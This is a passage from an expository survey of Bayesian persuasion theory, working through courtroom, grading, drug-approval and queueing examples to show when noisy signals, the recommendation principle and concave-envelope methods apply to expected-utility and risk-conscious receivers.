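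The sender's gain can leave the two parties with less than they could achieve together. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information*, call an outcome efficient if no other assignment of actions to states would make one party better off without making another worse off. Generically, an outcome can be efficient only if the number of actions that occur in each state, summed over the states, is less than the number of parties plus the number of states. The courtroom example meets this condition. The judge convicts all guilty defendants, but convicts some innocent ones and acquits others, so the total is three, which is less than the four given by two parties plus two states.

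Persuasion with two actions is always efficient, as Arieli and colleagues note from earlier work by Shota Ichihashi. They find that this no longer holds when the receiver chooses between one safe action and several risky ones, and the sender prefers any risky action to the safe one. The sender randomises his recommendations in several states to make the receiver take risks more often, and for a wide range of priors the total amount of randomisation is too high to be efficient. Some other rule would suit both parties better, although the receiver might not be willing to follow it.

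### Noise hidden in irrelevant detail

A school that grades by a fixed formula can get the benefit of noise without randomising. Kamenica and Lin call the formula *fair* if students with the same relevant attributes always receive the same grade.

To match the courtroom example, suppose 30 per cent of the students are able, employers hire anyone who is at least 50 per cent likely to be able, and the school wants every student hired. The school's best signal gives a top grade to every able student and to 3/7 of the others. The school could choose those others by date of birth, taking the ones born between January and early June. To an employer who sees only the grade, this signal is exactly as noisy as the prosecutor's investigation. This works only if employers don't know when a student was born. If they did, a top grade for someone born in October would prove ability.

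Kamenica and Lin assume that the distribution of the irrelevant attributes is *atomless* (no single value has positive probability), which lets the school divide students in any proportion. A six-digit candidate number would work nearly as well, since it would let the school get the proportion within one in a million of 3/7.

By the theorem, if a school in this setting can gain by committing to a grading policy, its ideal formula is generically unfair. If a fair formula is ideal, the school loses nothing by letting teachers grade at their own discretion. The policy need not fix every grade. For example, the University of Chicago Law School prescribes what share of students receives each narrow range of grades, and the university's business school caps the average grade in a course at B+. If a school prefers a partial rule like these to discretion, full commitment must be worth at least as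 much to it, so its ideal formula is unfair.

This doesn't prove that a school with a grading curve grades unfairly, because the school may be unable to commit to its ideal formula. Kamenica and Lin show that it would also grade unfairly under the curve if its preferences are *supermodular*, meaning roughly that it gains more from placing a student in a better job when the student is stronger. They leave the general case open. A cap on grades is also weak evidence of what a real school wants because, as Kamenica and Lin acknowledge, a school may impose one to stop professors from avoiding complaints by giving high grades. Their model treats the school and its professors as a single sender and leaves out the effect of grades on how hard students work.

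### States without atoms

Adding time of birth to a student's ability turns a two-valued state into a continuous one, and the school can then replace noise with a fixed rule. Zeng (2023), in *Derandomization of Persuasion Mechanisms*, proves that this is possible much more generally. In Zeng's model, there can be several receivers who have private information, report it to the sender's mechanism, receive messages and then play a game with one another. For any mechanism that randomises its messages, some deterministic mechanism has the same equilibria and gives every party the same payoffs in each of them. The theorem requires that:

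- the distribution of the state is atomless;
- the receivers have finitely many actions and the sender has finitely many messages;
- the state and the receivers' private information enter everyone's payoffs separably;
- the state is independent of that private information, although Zeng can relax this to some extent.

Zeng gives counterexamples showing that the theorem can fail if any one of the first three conditions is missing. The school meets all four conditions because its employers have no private information.

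In the following example, a continuous state removes the need for noise. A company wants a regulator to approve its drug. The regulator approves if the drug's expected quality is at least 3.2, and quality is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. The best partitional signal passes drugs of quality 3 and 4, so the regulator approves half of all drugs. Their average quality is 3.5, which is more than the regulator requires. If the company also passes half of the drugs of quality 2, chosen at random, the average falls to exactly 3.2 and the approval rate rises to 62.5 per cent. Now let quality be any number from 0.5 to 4.5, all equally likely. The company can then adjust the cut-off instead of randomising within a level of quality. If it passes every drug above 1.9, the average is again 3.2 and the regulator approves 65 per cent.

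Zeng offers the theorem as an explanation for why persuasion is often deterministic in practice, as with letter grades, bond ratings and bank stress tests. The theorem shows that noise is unnecessary in these cases, but it doesn't explain why a sender would avoid noise, because deterministic and noisy mechanisms lead to the same outcomes. Senders must have some other reason to prefer a deterministic mechanism, perhaps that it is easier to explain or check.

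Commitment can still be valuable here. Without it, the drug company would pass everything, and a regulator who expected this would approve nothing, because average quality is only 2.5. So commitment is worth 0.65 to the company, while noise adds nothing. Kamenica and Lin's theorem doesn't apply, because it requires a receiver who strictly prefers her action after every message of a partitional signal. With finitely many states, such a signal leaves her exactly indifferent only by coincidence, but with a continuous state the company can always choose a cut-off that does so.

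With a continuous set of actions, commitment can also have value when noise has none, even if there are only two states. Kamenica and Lin consider two equally likely states, 0 and 1, and a receiver who, like the assessor, reports her probability that the state is 1. The sender wants her report to exceed the true state by b, and his loss is the square of the report's distance from that target. When b is above one half, full disclosure is his only optimal signal, so he gains nothing from noise. He does gain from commitment, because full disclosure isn't a cheap-talk equilibrium: in state 0 he would rather claim that the state is 1.

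If the assessor must instead report in tenths, noise helps again, because a posterior of 0.05 rounds up to 0.1. With b equal to 1, a signal with posteriors of 0.05 and 1 improves on full disclosure by about 0.026, while commitment is worth more than 0.25. Kamenica and Lin note, from an example by Anton Kolotilin, Roberto Corrao and Alexander Wolitzky, that a committed sender may need noise when both states and actions are continuous.

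## What follows from expected utility being linear in the posterior

Apart from the judges who convict out of habit or because a statute tells them to, every receiver so far has maximised expected utility. At posterior μ, her payoff from action a is

U(a, μ) = Σ μ(ω) u(a, ω)

with the sum running over all states ω. The payoffs u(a, ω) are fixed numbers, and the posterior supplies only the weights. If a posterior is a mixture of two others, with weights λ and 1 − λ, the payoff is therefore the same mixture of their payoffs:

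U(a, λμ + (1 − λ)μ′) = λU(a, μ) + (1 − λ)U(a, μ′)

For example, the judge's expected utility from convicting is 0.2 when the probability of guilt is 0.2 and 0.6 when the probability is 0.6, so when the probability is 0.4, halfway between, her expected utility is 0.4.

The formula rests on the *independence axiom*. Under this axiom, someone who prefers lottery L to lottery M must also prefer a coin toss between L and any third lottery N to a toss of the same coin between M and N, whether or not the coin is fair. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a person who ranks all lotteries consistently and without sudden jumps obeys this axiom exactly when she maximises expected utility. Anunrojwong, Iyer and Lingenbrink (2022), in *Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents*, credit Mark Machina with singling out the axiom as the reason utility is "linear in the probabilities".

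A receiver who ranks actions by the cube of their expected utility makes the same choices as one who ranks them by expected utility itself, so linearity holds only up to an increasing transformation. A risk-averse person's expected utility is still linear in the posterior, because although she values her second million less than her first, she averages those values using her probabilities. The objective is nonlinear for a customer who joins a queue only if the average wait plus some multiple of its standard deviation is short enough, because a standard deviation is not an average.

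### Linear in the posterior or in the state

"Linear" has another meaning in this literature. *Persuasion with Non-Linear Preferences* (Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky, 2022) studies payoffs that are nonlinear in the *state*. In the paper's linear case, the receiver needs to know only the expected state. The assessor who loses (a − ω)² is such a receiver, since she reports the expected state and ignores everything else about her posterior.

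Suppose instead that the receiver's loss is the absolute distance between her report and the state. Her best report is then the median of her posterior. If she thinks the state is 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, she reports 0. If she is sure the state is 0.4, she reports 0.4, although the average state is the same in both cases. Her preferences are nonlinear in Kolotilin and colleagues' sense, but her expected payoff from any given report is still linear in the posterior, because she weights her losses by their posterior probabilities. Everything below therefore applies to her.

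The same is true of all the receivers in that paper and in its successor, *Persuasion and Matching* (2023). Both papers study which states the sender should pool in one message, and they find that he never needs to pool more than two. Neither covers receivers who violate the independence axiom.

### Merging messages

To choose between two actions, the receiver looks at the difference in their payoffs:

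U(a, μ) − U(a′, μ) = Σ μ(ω) [u(a, ω) − u(a′, ω)]

The difference in expected utility between two actions a and a′ is also linear in μ, so the posteriors at which they tie form a hyperplane. With two states, that is a single point, such as the judge's threshold of one half. With three states, the posteriors fill a triangle, and the hyperplane is a straight line across it. The receiver prefers a on one side of the hyperplane and a′ on the other. The *action region* of a, the set of posteriors at which a is best, consists of the posteriors that are on a's side of the hyperplane for every other action. This region is convex, so an action that is best at two posteriors is also best at every mixture of them.

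This is why the sender can merge messages. Suppose the prosecutor's investigation sorts 100 defendants as follows:

| Message | Defendants | Guilty | Posterior | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Confession" | 10 | 9 | 0.9 | convict |
| "Match" | 30 | 15 | 0.5 | convict |
| "Nothing found" | 60 | 6 | 0.1 | acquit |

If he reports only "confession or match" for the first two groups, the judge faces 40 defendants of whom 24 are guilty. Her posterior is 0.6, and she convicts all 40, as before.

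For the general proof, suppose messages s and t, sent with probabilities τ(s) and τ(t), both lead the receiver to take action a. If the two messages are merged into one, the receiver's posterior after it is the average of μₛ and μₜ, weighted by τ(s) and τ(t). At both μₛ and μₜ, the receiver's expected payoff from a minus that from any other action a′ is at least zero. This difference is linear in the posterior, so its value at the merged posterior is a weighted average of its values at μₛ and μₜ. It is therefore also at least zero, and a is still optimal. In every state, the receiver takes each action with the same probability as before, so neither party's expected payoff changes.

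The receiver can still choose a when ties are broken in the sender's favour. If the receiver is indifferent between a and a′ after the merger, the receiver must have been indifferent at both old posteriors. The sender liked a at least as much as a′ at each of them, and since he also maximises expected utility, he still does after the merger.

If the sender merges all the messages that lead to the same action, his signal has at most one message per action, and he can name each message after its action. The *recommendation principle* is that the sender loses nothing by using only messages that name an action, which the receiver then takes. Kamenica and Gentzkow call such signals "straightforward" and compare the result with the revelation principle in mechanism design. The revelation principle takes people's information as given, whereas here the sender designs the receiver's information.

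Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, summarise the argument by saying that every message leads to some action, so we can label it with that action. The argument also requires the receiver's action regions to be convex. When two messages share a label, the receiver can no longer tell them apart and her posterior changes, but convexity ensures that she still complies. Bergemann and Morris also list assumptions about the setting: the sender can choose any signal, the receiver can use information at no cost, there is only one sender, and nobody acts more than once.

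### The prosecutor's linear programme

The recommendation principle turns the sender's problem into one that a computer can solve directly. He has to choose only π(a | ω), the probability of recommending each action in each state. He wants to maximise

Σ μ₀(ω) π(a | ω) v(a, ω)

summed over all actions and states. In each state, the probabilities must be non-negative and add up to one. The receiver must also be willing to follow every recommendation. This gives an *obedience constraint* for each recommended action a and each alternative a′:

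Σ μ₀(ω) π(a | ω) [u(a, ω) − u(a′, ω)] ≥ 0

summed over states. Bayes's rule would normally put the overall probability of the recommendation in the denominator. But expected utility is linear in the posterior, so that probability divides every term equally, and multiplying by it removes it. The objective and the constraints are then linear in the unknown probabilities, which makes the problem a *linear programme*.

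For the prosecutor, let x be the probability of recommending conviction if the defendant is guilty, and y the probability if he is innocent. The programme is:

- maximise 0.3x + 0.7y
- subject to 0.3x ≥ 0.7y, so that the judge obeys "convict"
- and 0.7(1 − y) ≥ 0.3(1 − x), so that she obeys "acquit"
- with x and y between 0 and 1.

The second constraint holds whenever the first does. The pairs (x, y) that satisfy all the constraints form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 3/7). These correspond to silence, full disclosure and the best noisy signal, with payoffs of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. A linear programme on a triangle always has a solution at a corner. Without noise, x and y could only be 0 or 1, so the prosecutor could not choose the third corner.

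The programme also explains the prices used earlier to show that the prosecutor cannot get more than 0.6, which were two convictions for a guilty defendant and zero for an innocent one. Suppose the judge would tolerate one more innocent than guilty person among those she convicts. Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor could then convict 61 instead of 60, so one unit of slack in the obedience constraint is worth one conviction. Convicting a guilty defendant also adds a unit of slack, so it is worth two convictions in total. Convicting an innocent defendant uses up a unit of slack, which cancels the gain from the conviction itself. Kolotilin and colleagues interpret the prices in their own programme the same way, as the sender's direct payoff plus the value of the effect on obedience.

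Dughmi and Xu (2015), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, give an example with more states. An adviser recommends one of two stocks to an investor. Each stock is independently of type L, M or H, with equal probability:

| Type | Short-term return | Long-term return |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0 | 0 |
| M | slightly more than 1 | 1 |
| H | 2 | 0 |

The investor cares about short-term returns and the adviser about long-term returns. The adviser's expected payoff is 1/3 under both silence and full disclosure. Dughmi and Xu's best signal recommends the M stock if there is exactly one, and otherwise picks a stock at random. When it recommends the only M stock, the other is equally likely to be L or H. By obeying, the investor gains slightly more than 1 if the other stock is L and loses slightly less than 1 if it is H, so obeying is better for her on average. The random picks don't affect her choice,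 because they favour neither stock on average.

The adviser gets an M stock whenever there is one, which happens with probability 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, so no signal could do better. He needs only two messages for the nine states, and he doesn't need to randomise. If there is no M stock, he can recommend the one with the higher short-term return, and if the two are of the same type, he can always recommend the first. The investor then has even more reason to obey.

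The linear programme may still be too big to solve, because it has one variable for each pair of a state and an action. With ten such stocks, there are 59,049 states and 590,490 variables. Dughmi and Xu find an efficient method for stocks that are independent and identically distributed. They also prove that computing the adviser's best payoff is #P-hard when the stocks are independent but have different distributions, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known efficient solution.

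### What the receiver gains from information

The receiver's payoff from her best action at posterior μ is the maximum of U(a, μ) over actions a. Each U(a, μ) is linear in μ, so the maximum is convex. For the judge, this payoff is the larger of p and 1 − p, whose graph is a V with its lowest point at p = 1/2. The average of a convex function over the posteriors is at least its value at the prior, so information never lowers the receiver's expected payoff.

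Another way to see this is that she could always ignore the message and take her default action, as *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) points out. This argument also relies on linearity, which guarantees that the default action's average payoff over all the posteriors equals its payoff at the prior, so ignoring the message leaves her no worse off than never receiving it.

In the early 1950s, David Blackwell proved more generally that one signal is at least as good as another for every expected-utility maximiser exactly when someone who saw only the first signal's messages could reproduce the second signal by scrambling them at random. Scrambling can remove all the information from any signal, so the receiver never does better on average with no signal than with one. A particular message can still mislead her; for example, half of the defendants whom the judge convicts under the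 prosecutor's best signal are innocent.

The graph also shows why she reaches the correct verdict 70 per cent of the time with that signal, the same as with silence. The signal's posteriors, 0 and 0.5, both lie on the left arm of the V, which is straight. Information helps her only if her posterior sometimes falls strictly to the left of the kink and sometimes strictly to the right. The investigation with "confession" and "match" produces posteriors on both sides. She then convicts 40 defendants, 24 of them correctly, and acquits 60, 54 of them correctly, so 78 per cent of her verdicts are correct.

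Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same thing when a firm lets a consumer try a product she wouldn't otherwise buy. The best trial for the firm splits consumers into those who are sure the product doesn't suit them and those who are only just willing to buy it. A car salesman who tells some customers that a car won't suit them becomes more credible to the rest. On average, buyers do no better than if they had kept their money, so the firm takes the whole surplus. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if persuasion systematically harms people, limited rationality may be the reason.

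The sender lacks this protection because someone else chooses the action. *Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) notes that information can have negative value for the sender, as it did when his payoff was the square root of the assessor's report.

### Why persuasion cannot succeed after every message

The prosecutor's best signal still leads to acquittal 40 per cent of the time. No signal could make this judge convict after every message. More generally, no signal can make an expected-utility maximiser take an action after every message if they would refuse it at the prior.

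To prove it, suppose that some signal made her take action a after every message. Then for each message s and each alternative a′,

U(a, μₛ) ≥ U(a′, μₛ)

Multiplying both sides of U(a, μₛ) ≥ U(a′, μₛ) by τ(s), the probability of message s, and summing over all messages gives U(a, Σ τ(s)μₛ) on the left, by linearity. The posteriors average to the prior, so this equals U(a, μ₀), and the right side likewise becomes U(a′, μ₀). Therefore a is at least as good as every alternative at the prior, and the receiver would have taken it without any signal. The proof amounts to merging all the messages into one, which conveys no information.

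Anunrojwong and colleagues study a broader goal, *full persuasion*, in which the receiver takes the sender's favourite action in every state. If the sender has a single favourite action, full persuasion is possible exactly when the prior is a mixture of posteriors at which the receiver would take it. For an expected-utility maximiser, the action region is convex and already contains all such mixtures, so full persuasion is possible only if she would take the action at the prior anyway. If the sender's favourite varies with the state, he can fully persuade such a receiver only if she would comply when he named his favourite action in each state, a condition that Kamenica and Lin call felicitous. Receivers whose action regions are not convex can be more vulnerable to full persuasion.

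### Convex regions without linear payoffs

The merging argument used linearity only to show that action regions are convex. *The Recommendation Principle in Information Design* (Murra-Anton, Rubbini and Serrano, 2025) proves that if a receiver is *posterior-sufficient*, meaning that the signal and the message affect her choices only through the posterior, then the recommendation principle holds at every prior if and only if all her action regions are convex. The principle, as defined there, requires that recommendations be able to reproduce any pattern of actions that some other signal could produce. This definition does not involve the sender's payoff, so neither does the convexity test.

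If the set of posteriors at which the receiver takes each action is convex, messages that lead to the same action can be merged as before. For the converse, suppose that she would take action a at two posteriors but not at some mixture of them, and let that mixture be the prior. Under a signal that splits the prior into those two posteriors, she takes a every time. If its two messages are merged into a single recommendation of a, she learns nothing, so her belief stays at the prior and she does not take a.

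Murra-Anton and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a receiver who has two states and two actions. The first action pays its ordinary expected utility. The second pays

1/4 − p(1 − p) = (p − 1/2)²

which depends only on how certain she is. If the first action pays 1 in one state and 0 in the other, its expected payoff is p. The two curves then cross once, at about 0.134, so each action region is an interval and the principle holds. A single crossing is sufficient but not necessary, since the principle also holds if the curves never meet or if they meet only along one unbroken interval. With other payoffs it can fail. If the first action always paid 0.1, the curves would cross at about 0.184 and 0.816. The second action would be best at both ends but not in the middle, and the principle would fail.

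In another of their examples, one action has payoff p² and the other a constant payoff. If the constant is 1/4, the receiver takes the first action when p is at least 1/2, like the judge. Taking square roots turns the payoffs into p and 1/2, which are both linear in p, without changing which is larger, so she chooses as an expected-utility maximiser would. More generally, with two actions, if the sets of posteriors at which she takes each action are convex and overlap only at their boundary, that boundary is a hyperplane, and some expected-utility maximiser has the same one.

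With three actions, a receiver's action regions can all be convex even if her behaviour doesn't maximise any expected utility. Suppose a judge has two suspects, A and B, of whom at most one is guilty. If the probability that neither is guilty is above one half, she acquits both. If it is below one half, she convicts the likelier suspect, and at exactly one half she is willing to do either. Each of her three action regions is convex, so a prosecutor can merge messages that lead to the same action and simply recommend that action.

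But no expected-utility maximiser behaves like this. When the probability that neither is guilty is 0.5, the judge is indifferent between acquitting both and convicting A, whether A's probability of guilt is 0.5 and B's is 0 or both are 0.25. By linearity, an expected-utility maximiser who was indifferent in those two cases would also be indifferent if A's probability were 0 and B's were 0.5. But this judge would not be as willing to convict A as to acquit both when she knew A was innocent.

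The proof that persuasion cannot succeed after every message also requires only convex regions, since an action that is best at every posterior must then be best at their average. But the result about the value of information depends on the receiver's payoffs as well as her choices. A judge who scores conviction at √p and acquittal at √(1 − p) reaches the same verdicts as the original judge at every posterior. Her score is √0.7, or about 0.84, if the prosecutor stays silent, and averages 0.6 × √0.5 + 0.4 × 1, or about 0.82, under the prosecutor's best signal, so the investigation makes her worse off on this scale. On the original judge's scale, which squares these scores, she neither gains nor loses. Her verdicts are the same on both scales, so we cannot tell from them which scale is the right one to average. We would have to ask her, before any message arrived, whether she wanted the investigation.

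## Whether noise still helps when the receiver's objective is nonlinear

To plan his investigation, the prosecutor has to predict the verdict that each message will produce. He can do this whenever the judge uses *interim evaluation*, which means that she ranks the verdicts after hearing the message, using only her posterior. She need not rank them by expected utility. Anunrojwong and colleagues write ρ(μ, a) for the receiver's score for action a at posterior μ, and they let it be nonlinear in μ because people often depart from expected utility. In choice problems that Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, many people choose a certain gain over a larger but slightly risky one, then switch when the same chance of winning is removed from both options. This switch violates the independence axiom.

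### Four nonlinear scores

In the examples below, the judge gets 1 for convicting a guilty defendant, −1 for convicting an innocent one, and 0 for any acquittal. Her expected utility from convicting is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so if she maximised expected utility, she would still convict whenever p is at least one half.

**Mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation.** The score is

E[u(a, ω)] − β × SD[g(a, ω)]

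where β measures how much the receiver dislikes uncertainty. The quantity g can be her payoff or something else that she wants to be able to predict, such as a waiting time. If g is the judge's payoff, conviction scores 2p − 1 − 2β√(p(1 − p)). Finance and traffic models often use this rule, but it has an odd consequence. Someone with β = 1 would refuse a free ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning £10, because the mean is £1 and the standard deviation is £3. The rule therefore breaks monotonicity, the requirement that an option which is never worse in any outcome should not score worse. Monotonicity is one of the axioms for *coherent* risk measures in Liu (2026), in *Bayesian Risk Preference Persuasion*. Anunrojwong and colleagues reply that such axioms make sense for managing a portfolio but may not describe how people decide.

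Under **value-at-risk**, an action's score is the lowest payoff that remains after excluding the worst fraction r of cases. If r is 0.25, conviction scores 1 when p is at least 0.75 and −1 otherwise. The score doesn't depend on how bad the excluded cases are, so the judge's threshold would stay at 0.75 even if her payoff from a wrongful conviction were −1,000 instead of −1.

**Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR).** The score is the average payoff over the worst fraction r of cases, so the size of the losses matters. With r = 1 it is expected utility. Chen (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver*, uses the formula

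CVaR = the maximum over b of { b − (1/r) × E[max(b − u(a, ω), 0)] }

The best b is the payoff at the edge of the worst fraction, and the subtracted term lowers it to the average within that fraction. Chen proves that with finitely many states, it is enough to try the action's possible payoffs as values of b. For conviction, b = −1 gives −1 and b = 1 gives 1 − 2(1 − p)/r, and the score is the larger of the two. In general, the score is the maximum of finitely many expressions that are linear in the posterior, so it is convex and piecewise linear.

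**Prospect-theory weights.** Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory replaces probabilities with decision weights, which can exaggerate extreme outcomes. The score is

Σ f_ω(μ) u(a, ω)

where f_ω(μ) is the weight on state ω. For example, a judge who gives guilt a weight of p² and innocence a weight of 1 − p² exaggerates the chance of a wrongful conviction. Conviction then scores 2p² − 1.

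### Why the concave envelope survives

The posterior still determines all four judges' verdicts, and the prosecutor still maximises expected utility, so the envelope argument applies unchanged. Anunrojwong and colleagues confirm this for receivers with nonlinear objectives in general.

They also observe that the sender could start from the receiver's action regions and ignore her scores altogether. The table applies this to the four rules, with parameters chosen for illustration and a prior of 0.3:

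| How the judge scores conviction | She convicts from | Full disclosure | Best noisy signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Prospect-theory weights p² and 1 − p² | 0.707 | 0.3 | 0.424 |
| Mean minus half the standard deviation | 0.724 | 0.3 | 0.415 |
| Value-at-risk, r = 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| CVaR, r = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

In every row, the best signal splits the prior into posteriors of 0 and the judge's threshold. Noise is worth less to the prosecutor in the nonlinear rows only because the thresholds are higher there. An expected-utility judge with a threshold of 0.75 would also give him 0.4.

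Kamenica and Gentzkow's condition for some signal to benefit the sender also carries over, as long as the receiver strictly prefers her default action at the prior and at all posteriors near it. Chen notes that if an optimal signal exists, the sender never needs more posteriors than there are states, whatever the receiver's score.

An optimal signal exists if every action region includes its boundary, which is always true when the scores are continuous in the posterior. Value-at-risk scores can jump, however, and at a posterior of exactly 0.75 the value-at-risk judge scores conviction at 1 and strictly prefers it to acquittal. This suits the prosecutor, but a sender who wanted acquittals would need posteriors just below 0.75 and could only approach his best payoff.

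### A judge who looks at the worst cases

The CVaR judge shows how the value of noise changes as the receiver becomes more cautious. The calculations here are illustrations built on Chen's formula. Acquittal always scores 0, so she convicts when

1 − 2(1 − p)/r ≥ 0, which means p ≥ 1 − r/2

To see why, suppose r is 0.5 and 100 defendants all drew the same message. She looks at the 50 worst outcomes of convicting them. If 25 of the defendants are innocent, those outcomes are 25 wrongful convictions and 25 correct ones, and their payoffs average to 0. With one more innocent defendant, the average would be negative and she would acquit.

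At a prior of 0.3, the prosecutor's best signal produces posteriors of 0 and 1 − r/2, and his payoff is

0.3 / (1 − r/2)

With r = 0.5 his payoff is 0.4. Out of 100 defendants, his investigation returns "guilty" for all 30 who are guilty and 10 of the 70 who are innocent, and all 40 are convicted. With r = 0.1 his payoff is about 0.316, and fewer than two innocent defendants per hundred are convicted. Full disclosure gives him 0.3 at every r, so noise raises his payoff by 0.3r/(2 − r). This gain shrinks towards zero as r approaches zero, but it is positive for every r above zero.

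Caution can also make noise more valuable. Suppose a defence lawyer designs the investigation and the judge now breaks ties in favour of acquittal. If the prior probability of guilt is 0.9, full disclosure wins an acquittal 10 per cent of the time. The lawyer's best noisy signal produces posteriors of 1 − r/2 and 1. The judge acquits at the lower posterior, which occurs with probability 0.1/(r/2) = 0.2/r. Once r falls to 0.2, the judge acquits on the prior alone, and the lawyer does best to reveal nothing.

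| r | Judge's threshold | Prosecutor's best payoff (prior 0.3) | Defence lawyer's best payoff (prior 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.343 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.316 | 1, by silence |

As r falls from 1 to 0.25, the lawyer's gain from noise grows from 0.1 to 0.7. Acquittal is the safe verdict, so a judge who worries more about the worst cases is easier to persuade to acquit and harder to persuade to convict.

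Chen generalises this to any receiver who uses CVaR to choose between two actions in two states. The *risk premium* of an action is its expected payoff minus its CVaR. Suppose the receiver has a single threshold and takes the riskier action above it. If that action has the higher premium at the expected-utility threshold, her CVaR threshold is higher than her expected-utility threshold. If the premiums are equal there, the two thresholds are equal. With r = 0.5, the judge's premium at a posterior of one half is 1 for conviction and 0 for acquittal, so her threshold rises. Chen also proves that each action region is an interval in this two-by-two setting, so the sender can draw the envelope as he would for an expected-utility receiver.

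The prosecutor could mistake this judge for an expected-utility maximiser with a stronger aversion to wrongful convictions. Her threshold of 1 − r/2 is the same as that of an expected-utility judge whose loss from a wrongful conviction is (2 − r)/r times her gain from a correct one. That ratio is 3 when r is 0.5 and 19 when r is 0.1. The resemblance depends on her evaluating her options after she receives the message, because she may behave quite differently if she chooses a plan in advance.

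### Payoff constants that change the verdict

The judge's payoffs in this example differ from those in the original courtroom table. To get from one table to the other, add 1 to the payoffs of both verdicts when the defendant is innocent:

| | Convict, guilty | Convict, innocent | Acquit, guilty | Acquit, innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs in this example | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Original payoffs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

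An expected-utility judge ranks the two verdicts the same way under either table, because the change adds 1 − p to the expected payoff of both. Economists often use such changes to simplify a problem, for example by setting the payoff of the default action to zero in every state.

Under CVaR, the change can alter her choices. With the original payoffs, the value of convicting is the larger of 0 and 1 − (1 − p)/r, and the value of acquitting is the larger of 0 and 1 − p/r. If r is 0.5, she convicts when p is at least 0.5 instead of at least 0.75, and the prosecutor's best payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

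If r is 0.1, both verdicts score 0 at every posterior from 0.1 to 0.9, because the worst tenth of cases consists entirely of mistakes either way. In that range, the judge's verdict depends on how she breaks ties. If she breaks them in the prosecutor's favour, she convicts at the prior of 0.3, so he needs no investigation. If she breaks them the other way, she convicts only above 0.9. For the expected-utility judge, the tie-breaking rule mattered at only one posterior.

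Liu's axioms for coherent risk measures help explain this. *Translation invariance* requires that adding a sure amount c to every outcome changes the score by exactly c. CVaR satisfies this axiom, so adding the same constant in every state is harmless. But the axiom does not cover an amount that depends on the state. Such an amount can change which outcomes are worst, and can do so differently for each action.

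With the payoffs in this example, only conviction is risky, because the judge's payoff from acquittal is the same whether or not the defendant is guilty, whereas a cautious judge with the original payoffs fears both mistakes. Anyone who models a receiver with a nonlinear score therefore has to decide what counts as a bad outcome, which isn't necessary under expected utility.

### When noise adds nothing

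Suppose the judge ranks verdicts by their worst possible outcome. With the payoffs of 1, −1 and 0, conviction scores −1 if there is any doubt about guilt, so she convicts only when she is certain. As in the earlier case with this threshold, noise does not help the prosecutor.

Noise can be just as useless to the prosecutor when the judge maximises expected utility, which is linear in the posterior, so this case does not show that nonlinearity destroys the value of noise. If the judge gets 0 instead of 1 for convicting a guilty defendant, her expected payoff from conviction is −(1 − p), which equals the payoff from acquittal only when p is 1. She breaks that tie in the prosecutor's favour and otherwise acquits.

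Noise can also add nothing because full disclosure already succeeds every time. Imagine a customer who is offered a delivery that will come either in the morning or in the afternoon. She doesn't mind which, but she wants to plan her day. Let p be the probability that it comes in the morning, and suppose that accepting scores 0.3 minus the standard deviation of a variable equal to 1 for morning and 0 for afternoon:

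0.3 − √(p(1 − p))

Declining scores 0, so she accepts when p is at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. At a prior of 0.3 she declines, but she always accepts if the company tells her the time. A noisy signal with posteriors of 0.1 and 0.9 would do equally well, but no signal can do better than making her always accept. If an expected-utility maximiser would refuse an offer at the prior, no signal can make them accept it after every message.

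Noise can help the sender when the receiver is a buyer who accepts only at intermediate beliefs. Anunrojwong and colleagues point out that nonlinear objectives arise naturally when someone buys data before making a further decision. Suppose a factory manager must guess whether a machine is faulty and gets 1 for a correct guess. For a price of 0.4, she can buy a report that reveals the answer. If she believes the machine is faulty with probability p, she expects 0.6 from buying the report and the larger of p and 1 − p from guessing without it, so she buys when p is from 0.4 to 0.6. At a prior of 0.3, the seller makes no sale if he stays silent or reveals the state for free. If he instead offers a noisy free sample that moves her belief to either 0 or 0.4, he sells the report 75 per cent of the time.

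This manager maximises expected utility at every step. Her score for not buying is nonlinear only because it combines two later actions, guessing "faulty" and guessing "sound". If the seller lists three actions instead of two, all her scores become linear, and his best payoff is still 0.75.

| Receiver accepts or convicts at | Silence | Full disclosure | Best signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only (judge who must be certain) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
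| 0.75 and above (CVaR judge, r = 0.5) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 and below, or 0.9 and above (delivery customer) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 (factory manager) | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

The prior is 0.3 in every row, and the sender always wants acceptance or conviction. The set of posteriors in the left-hand column determines the shape of his value function, and that shape determines whether noise helps him. Once the set is known, it makes no difference whether the receiver's score is linear.

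Anunrojwong and colleagues apply their method to a queue that customers cannot see. Service takes one unit of time on average, and new customers arrive at a rate of 0.95 per unit. Each customer joins only if her expected time in the system plus 2.5 standard deviations is at most 7.5 units. The operator wants as many as possible to join and can tell them something about the queue's length. The prior isn't fixed in advance, because customers' decisions affect how long the queue tends to be.

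With full disclosure, customers join when at most two people are ahead of them, and in the long run about 77 per cent of arrivals join. A partitional signal that reveals only whether fewer than four people are ahead raises the share to 82 per cent, since customers who learn that there are fewer than four are still willing to join. The optimal signal is noisy. For example, a customer with three people ahead of her may receive any of three messages, all of which persuade her to join. Some customers with four people ahead now join as well, but the share rises only to about 83 per cent, so the partitional signal provides most of the operator's gain and noise adds about one percentage point. Noise matters more in another of Anunrojwong and colleagues' examples, with four equally likely states, where it raises the probability of acceptance from 3/4 to 1.

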